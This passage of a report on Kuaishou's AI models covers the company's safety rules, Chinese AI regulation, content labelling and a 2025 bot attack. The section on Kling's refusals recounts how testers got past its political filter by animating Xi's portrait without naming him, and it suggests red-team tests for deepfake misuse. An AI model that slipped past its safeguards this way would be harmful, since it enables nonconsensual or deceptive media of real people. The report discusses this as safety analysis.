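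In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the KwaiKAT team describes tracing training problems to faults in the test environment. Training had often crashed or progressed slowly, and the developers had spent considerable effort adjusting the learning algorithm. An audit then found that about 16% of the model's practice runs contained an environment fault, such as a timeout or a wrongly marked result, so training sometimes penalized the model for correct work. Repairs cut the share of faulty runs to below 2%, and crashes became about ten times rarer.

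The team compared KAT-Coder-V2.5 with Chinese models from Zhipu (GLM) and Moonshot (Kimi), and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8:

| Test | KAT-Coder-V2.5 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K2.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 65.2 | 62.1 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| KAT Code Bench, Kuaishou's own programming work | 53.1 | 50.3 | 48.9 | 57.3 |
| PinchBench, use of software tools | 94.9 | 87.0 | 80.7 (K2.7-Code) | 93.5 |
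| KAT Claw Bench, Kuaishou's own office and business tasks | 85.5 | 86.8 | 85.2 | 90.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 60.7 | 77.9 | 73.0 | 84.6 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 50.3 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 |

In July, KAT-Coder was close to the best available model at repairing software but well behind on command-line tasks. Kuaishou left OpenAI's and Google's models out of the comparison and wrote two of the six tests itself. Those two tests still indicate what the company wants from the model, because they include tasks from live streaming, online shopping and advertising.

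Kuaishou sells access to the full model through StreamLake, its business-services brand. It later released a smaller open version, Kwaipilot's *KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev*, built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Early training failed when the model began making more than 70 tool calls in a single turn, so the team penalized this. The team reported that the finished model scored 69.4% on SWE-bench Verified, another software-repair test, compared with 64.4% for the original Qwen. But Alibaba's own score for Qwen was about 10 points higher than the team's, a gap twice as large as the improvement. Kuaishou's training probably helped, but a developer choosing between the two should test both.

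### Who runs the teams

Gai was the most senior person in charge of all this work until autumn 2026. In a company statement carried by DIGITIMES, he presented KwaiYii, a recommendation model and a visual-generation model as the main parts of Kuaishou's AI. He is a core contributor to Keye-VL-2.0 and a technical lead on KAT-Coder-V2.5, as is Li Han, whose foundation-model group was part of community science. Song Chengru, another core contributor to Keye-VL-2.0, shares a name with a co-author of Gai and Li's 2018 Deep Interest Network paper. Keye seems to have come out of the same recommendation group as Kling.

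Zhou Guorui, that paper's first author, also moved to Kuaishou and worked on OneRec, a model that generates a user's recommendations directly instead of filtering videos in several stages. His current job is uncertain. He is not among the contributors to Keye-VL-2.0, but that alone does not show that he has left Kuaishou.

Kwaipilot's leadership has changed more visibly. *Kuaishou*, from the third-party directory labindex, lists Zhan Zizheng as Kwaipilot's head, which fits his position as first and corresponding author of the KAT-V1 report. That listing is probably out of date, because neither of the 2026 KAT-Coder reports lists him. The technical leads in March were Sun Ming, Ye Lin and Chen Bin. By July, they were Sun, Luo Cheng, Yang Chen, Li and Gai.

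KAT-V1 has 30 authors, only three of whom appear on the July 2026 report. Some of the others may have been interns or outside academics, but the staff still changed almost completely in a year. Several people, including Rao Chongling and Jia Jinghui, worked on both KAT-Coder-V2.5 and Keye-VL-2.0. Gai and Li's arrival as technical leads suggests that Kuaishou was bringing the two groups together under community science, although neither report includes an organisation chart.

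Other teams work on AI too. A Kwai account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face specialises in Portuguese, Arabic and Indonesian, languages spoken where Kuaishou runs its overseas app. BestHub's *Kuaishou Large Model* describes models that set advertisers' bids in real time.

### What stays with Kuaishou

The July agreements move the Kling business and do not mention the language models, so Keye and KAT most likely remain with the parent. Their uses also suggest this. The Keye team plans to use its model in Kuaishou's app to match videos to viewers, judge the quality of posts and label them for advertisers, while KAT helps Kuaishou's own programmers.

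The boundary is less clear for individual engineers. Training a video generator requires accurate written descriptions of a huge number of clips, which is close to what Keye does, and the Keye team also plans to automate video editing. Kling's avatar system already uses language models to plan its shots. Kling could train such models itself, buy the service from Kuaishou or take some of the staff. Public sources do not show which it has chosen.

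The separation also means that Gai, and reportedly Li, no longer work on the language models. Cheng now runs community science, so the foundation-model group probably reports to him.

| | Kling | Keye | KAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Gai, as chief executive of Beijing Kling | Probably community science, under Cheng | Probably the same, with Sun Ming as a technical lead |
| Income | About RMB 1.1 billion in 2025 | Indirect, through the app's advertising and shopping | Sales through StreamLake and savings on Kuaishou's own programming |
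| Weights | Closed | Open | Open for KAT-V1 and V2.5-Dev; full V2.5 sold as a service |

Kuaishou is more open with the models that earn less. Customers pay for access to Kling, and publishing its weights would let people use it without paying Kuaishou. Keye is valuable to Kuaishou mostly because of the videos and users it is applied to, which competitors wouldn't get by downloading the model.

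## What have Kuaishou and its leaders said and done about AI regulation and safety?

Kuaishou's statements and actions on AI safety mostly concern what its app recommends, what its models will produce and how it labels their output. This focus on content goes back to 2018, before Kling or KwaiYii existed, when a scandal over the app's recommendation algorithm led then-chief executive Su Hua to apologize.

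### The 2018 crisis

On 31 March 2018, state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) showed teenage girls, some apparently as young as 13, posting videos of their pregnancies and babies. CCTV criticised Kuaishou for leaving the accounts up and recommending them to other users, according to Caixin's *Livestreaming App Apologizes After State TV Exposé of Teenage Mothers* (2018). Sixth Tone reported that the company apologised on Weibo the next day and deleted videos and accounts.

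Kuaishou issued a longer apology on 3 April and threatened to suspend young mothers' accounts, according to The China Project's *Kuaishou takes down hundreds of videos featuring teen moms*. Su admitted that Kuaishou had carried content "that should not have been there" and thanked CCTV for its criticism. The company said its algorithms would now recommend only content that complied with the law and with "social norms". Chinese media also quoted Su as arguing that an algorithm has the values of the people behind it, so its flaws are flaws in those values. RADII's *Apps removed, teen livestreamers banned in latest push to filter vulgar content* adds that Kuaishou promised to switch off automatic recommendation. The app still depends on it, so any shutdown was partial or brief.

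On 4 April the national broadcasting regulator nevertheless announced "rectification measures" for Kuaishou and the news app Toutiao, and app stores removed Kuaishou. Toutiao's founder soon published his own apology, which MCLC's *Tech shame in the new era* describes as made under extreme political pressure. Su faced much the same pressure, so his words are better evidence of what the authorities wanted to hear than of his private views. Still, he accepted that Kuaishou was responsible for what its algorithm promoted, when he could have blamed the people posting the videos. A journalism professor quoted in Zhang and Liu's *Government moves to clean up internet content* (2018) also blamed the "wrong values behind the algorithms".

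The views of Kling's current leaders are harder to establish. Wan Pengfei's July 2025 interview at the Shanghai AI conference and Gai Kun's accounts of how Kling began mainly provide information on competitors, computing power and product design. They give little indication of what either man thinks about deepfakes, copyright, jobs or the risks of more advanced AI, but this does not show that they are indifferent. Cheng Yixiao's responsibility is clearer than his opinions, since he chairs both Kuaishou and Beijing Kling.

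### Kuaishou's internal rules

In 2025 Kuaishou adopted three sets of internal AI rules, covering labelling, the security of large models and the security of applications that use them. Kuaishou's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published on 24 April, describes the main requirements. Staff must review where training data comes from, remove identifying details and control the quality of model output. Before launch, models must pass a test for bias, such as unfair credit decisions or poor recognition of some accents. A team of legal, data and sociology experts reviews high-risk uses, such as recruitment.

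Departments must also submit a security assessment before they use a large model with plugins or other tools, and they must log its operations and any data it sends outside the company. This rule is particularly relevant to programming agents like KAT-Coder. If an agent does something harmful, staff should be able to work out what happened from the logs.

These rules are sensible, but it is hard to tell how strict they are in practice. Kuaishou does not give a pass mark for the bias test, say how many models have failed it, or name the head of the ethics review team. It is also unclear whether the team reviews Kling, because Kuaishou's two examples of high-risk uses are recruitment and risk control.

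Responsibility is clearer in areas other than AI. Kuaishou's chairman heads its Ethics Committee, which deals with corruption rather than AI. A founder heads the committee on protecting minors, and senior managers sit on the information security committee. The board's Corporate Governance Committee oversees environmental, social and governance matters, and the list of 29 such issues includes "AI security and governance".

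The privacy rules require teams to clean training data and avoid using people's personal information or business secrets. Kuaishou does not explain how it applies these rules to the videos people post on its app, which may include faces, voices and homes. Users must tick a separate box before they enter an AI application, but that does not cover everyone who appears in training clips.

Kuaishou also cites two standards as evidence that its AI governance is sound. In a press release, Kuaishou (2026) says that its platform for developing large models was certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification shows that an organisation has procedures for handling AI risks, not that a particular model is safe. KwaiYii also passed a pilot self-assessment against the second standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which sets China's basic security requirements for generative AI services.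 It reached what Kuaishou calls a foundational level of security.

In April 2025, Kuaishou invited outside security researchers to look for vulnerabilities in the Chinese and international versions of Kling. Such testing helps show whether someone could break into Kling, but not whether an ordinary user could make a harmful video with it.

### What Chinese law requires

China regulates generative AI through several overlapping rules, most of them issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC's investment fund also holds a small stake in Beijing Kling.

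| Rule | In force from | Main duties for a service such as Kling or KwaiYii |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register algorithms that could influence public opinion |
| Provisions on deep synthesis (AI-made or altered media) | January 2023 | Verify users' identities, and tell them to get consent from people whose faces or voices they edit |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; pass a security assessment and register if the service could influence public opinion |
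| Measures on labelling AI content | September 2025 | Add visible and hidden labels |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Face higher maximum fines for security failures; the law also calls for AI ethics rules and risk monitoring |

The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including the Chinese version of Kling and a public chatbot based on KwaiYii. They do not cover models that a company uses only internally, so the version of KAT that helps Kuaishou's own programmers is probably exempt. Moving Kling to a new company complicates compliance because Kling's registrations need to match the company that provides the service. That probably helps explain why the investors set a deadline for Beijing Kling's filings.

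The security assessment largely tests content. GB/T 45654-2025 grew out of a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination, and breaches of privacy and business ethics. Under that document, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from its own test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot avoid every difficult subject.

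Officials have also tested models themselves. A July 2024 *Financial Times* report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, describes a mandatory CAC review to check that language models "embody core socialist values". ByteDance and Alibaba were among the companies required to take part. Such a review can protect users from some harmful answers, but it also enforces the government's political line.

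Kuaishou has helped write some of these requirements, which is the clearest example of the company shaping AI regulation. It reports that it was deeply involved in drafting both GB/T 45654-2025 and the national labelling standard, and that it led the official guide to hidden labels in video files. A large video company knows which labels will survive uploading and compression, so its advice is useful. But it also has an interest in rules that are cheap to follow, and Kuaishou later assessed its own KwaiYii model against a standard it had helped draft.

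### How labelling works

Kuaishou has labelling duties both as the maker of Kling and as the owner of an app where people post AI videos. Under the September 2025 measures, a video generator must put a visible notice in the picture and hidden information in the file. This information shows that AI made the content and includes the provider's identity and a reference number for the item.

When someone uploads the file, the app should read this information and tell viewers that AI made the video. If the hidden label is missing but the uploader declares that AI made the video, the app marks it as possibly AI-generated. With neither a label nor a declaration, the app looks for signs of AI generation and, if it finds any, marks the video as suspected AI-generated. A screen recording, for example, may not carry over the original file's hidden label, so catching deliberate deception depends on the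 final check.

A provider can supply a file without the visible notice if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. This matters to film-makers, who do not want a notice across a finished shot. Kling has offered paying subscribers downloads without its watermark, but in China those files should still carry the hidden label.

On its own app, Kuaishou goes further and sorts AI content by risk. It blocks or limits the spread of high-risk material, such as misinformation, and adds warnings to misleading or controversial videos. Entertainment with no obvious harm gets a label saying that AI made it or is suspected of making it. Software does most of the sorting, and human reviewers check what it flags as suspicious. Kling made more than 600 million videos in 2025, or about 1.6 million a day, which is too many for people to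 check them all.

ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* raises the question of whether labelling protects users or lets platforms avoid responsibility. It probably does some of both. A label can stop a viewer from mistaking an invented flood for a real one, but it does little for a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video, because the harm remains even if every viewer knows the video is fake. To prevent that harm, a platform has to refuse to make the video or remove it quickly.

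### What Kling has refused to make

In July 2024, the technology site TechCrunch tested Kling with politically sensitive prompts. According to Digital Trends, the prompts Kling refused included "Democracy in China" and one about President Xi Jinping walking. TechCrunch also reported that Kling refused a prompt about the Tiananmen Square protests, and that the service returned only a vague error message. Kling had just opened to anyone with an email address, so the restrictions also affected people outside China.

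The filter was easy to get around. TechCrunch found that Kling would animate a portrait of Xi if the written request did not name him. This suggests that the system checked text but did little to screen images, a serious weakness in a tool that accepts photographs. The same gap could have let someone animate a photograph of a private person without permission. Kling has had several major versions since then, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

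More recent work covers other companies' models. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes three Chinese chatbots that gave almost identical answers on human rights and China's political system, no matter how the testers phrased their questions. KwaiYii was not one of the three, but it faces the same legal pressure and may behave similarly.

Sexual deepfakes are a more urgent problem for video models. In 404 Media's *Chinese AI video generators unleash a flood of new nonconsensual porn*, Hany Farid, an expert on synthetic media at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that these tools need safeguards against making intimate images without consent. He points to image generators that check both the user's request and the finished picture. Farid criticizes this type of product in general, so his comments don't show how often Kling fails. They do suggest that a better test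 than TechCrunch's would be to give Kling photographs of consenting volunteers, ask for sexual or fraudulent videos in many different ways, and count how many requests succeed.

### The December 2025 attack

Kuaishou's content controls failed on the night of 22 December 2025. At about 10 p.m., attackers began using about 17,000 bot accounts to broadcast pornographic and violent material, according to Li's *AI-powered cyberattack on Kuaishou exposes need to bolster defenses* (2025). The videos ran for about 90 minutes (Liu, *China's TikTok rival flooded with porn and violent video in cyberattack*). Kuaishou suspended access to live streams, notified regulators and the police, and blamed "black and gray market" actors (people who run illegal or semi-legal online businesses) (Caixin, *Kuaishou Halts Livestreams After Moderation Failure Floods Platform With Explicit Content*, 2025).

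The published details of the attack mostly describe automation, though Li calls it AI-powered. Ordinary software can control thousands of accounts, and nothing in the published details suggests that Kling made the videos. The attack is relevant to AI safety because it exposed the limits of Kuaishou's moderation. A system that works when a few people break the rules may fail when thousands of accounts do so at once, and Li's experts concluded that human reviewers alone could not keep up.

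On 6 February 2026 the Beijing branch of the internet regulator fined Kuaishou RMB 119.1 million (about USD 17 million). Cao (2026), in *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities*, reports that the regulator found the company had not dealt promptly with security weaknesses or acted immediately to stop illegal broadcasts. MLex's *Chinese app Kuaishou fined 119.1 million yuan for cybersecurity, content lapses* (2026) reports that the fine was based on the Cybersecurity Law and the Administrative Penalty Law. The fine equalled about seven hours of Kuaishou's 2025 revenue, so the order to improve and the bad publicity probably mattered more.

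An AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026) describes the fine as Kuaishou's third penalty in six months, after one for harmful material in the app's list of popular searches and another for overcharging merchants.

Kuaishou apologised on the day of the fine, admitting weaknesses in its risk awareness, security systems, emergency alerts and internal management. Cao attributes the apology to the company, whereas Su spoke in his own name in 2018. The annual report came out eleven weeks later, but its chapters on information security and live streaming do not mention the attack. According to these chapters, Kuaishou fixed 97.3% of the vulnerabilities found on its main platform and promises to repair critical ones within 24 hours. Those figures are much less reassuring because the chapters leave out the year's most serious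 security failure.

### Is content control a form of AI safety?

Controlling content is a large part of safety for a video model. The most likely harms from Kling are fake news footage, fraud and sexual images of real people, and checks on requests, finished videos and uploads all help prevent them. Kuaishou's internal procedures for blocking a launch over bias could also be used for other risks, such as a model that helps people commit crimes.

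But a safety test finds only the problems it is designed to detect, so a model could pass a test on all 31 official risks and still write insecure code or delete the wrong files. A Chinese regulator may also count a refusal to illustrate "Democracy in China" as a success, though refusing protects the government rather than the user. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to define what levels of severe risk would be unacceptable and to assess their most capable models against them. Kuaishou's chapter on AI ethics and security sets no such thresholds.

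This objection is much stronger for KAT-Coder than for Kling. KAT-Coder can find and fix software flaws, so it may also help someone exploit them. Checking its answers for pornography or political dissent would reveal very little about this risk. The right tests would give the model realistic hacking requests, or put it in a practice system with files it had been told not to touch, and record what it did.

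Open release makes such testing more important. People use Kling through Kuaishou's servers, so the company can change its filters at any time. Once someone downloads Keye or one of the open KAT models, Kuaishou can no longer see the requests, add a filter or withdraw the model. Any safeguards have to come from the model's training, and users can often weaken them by training it further.
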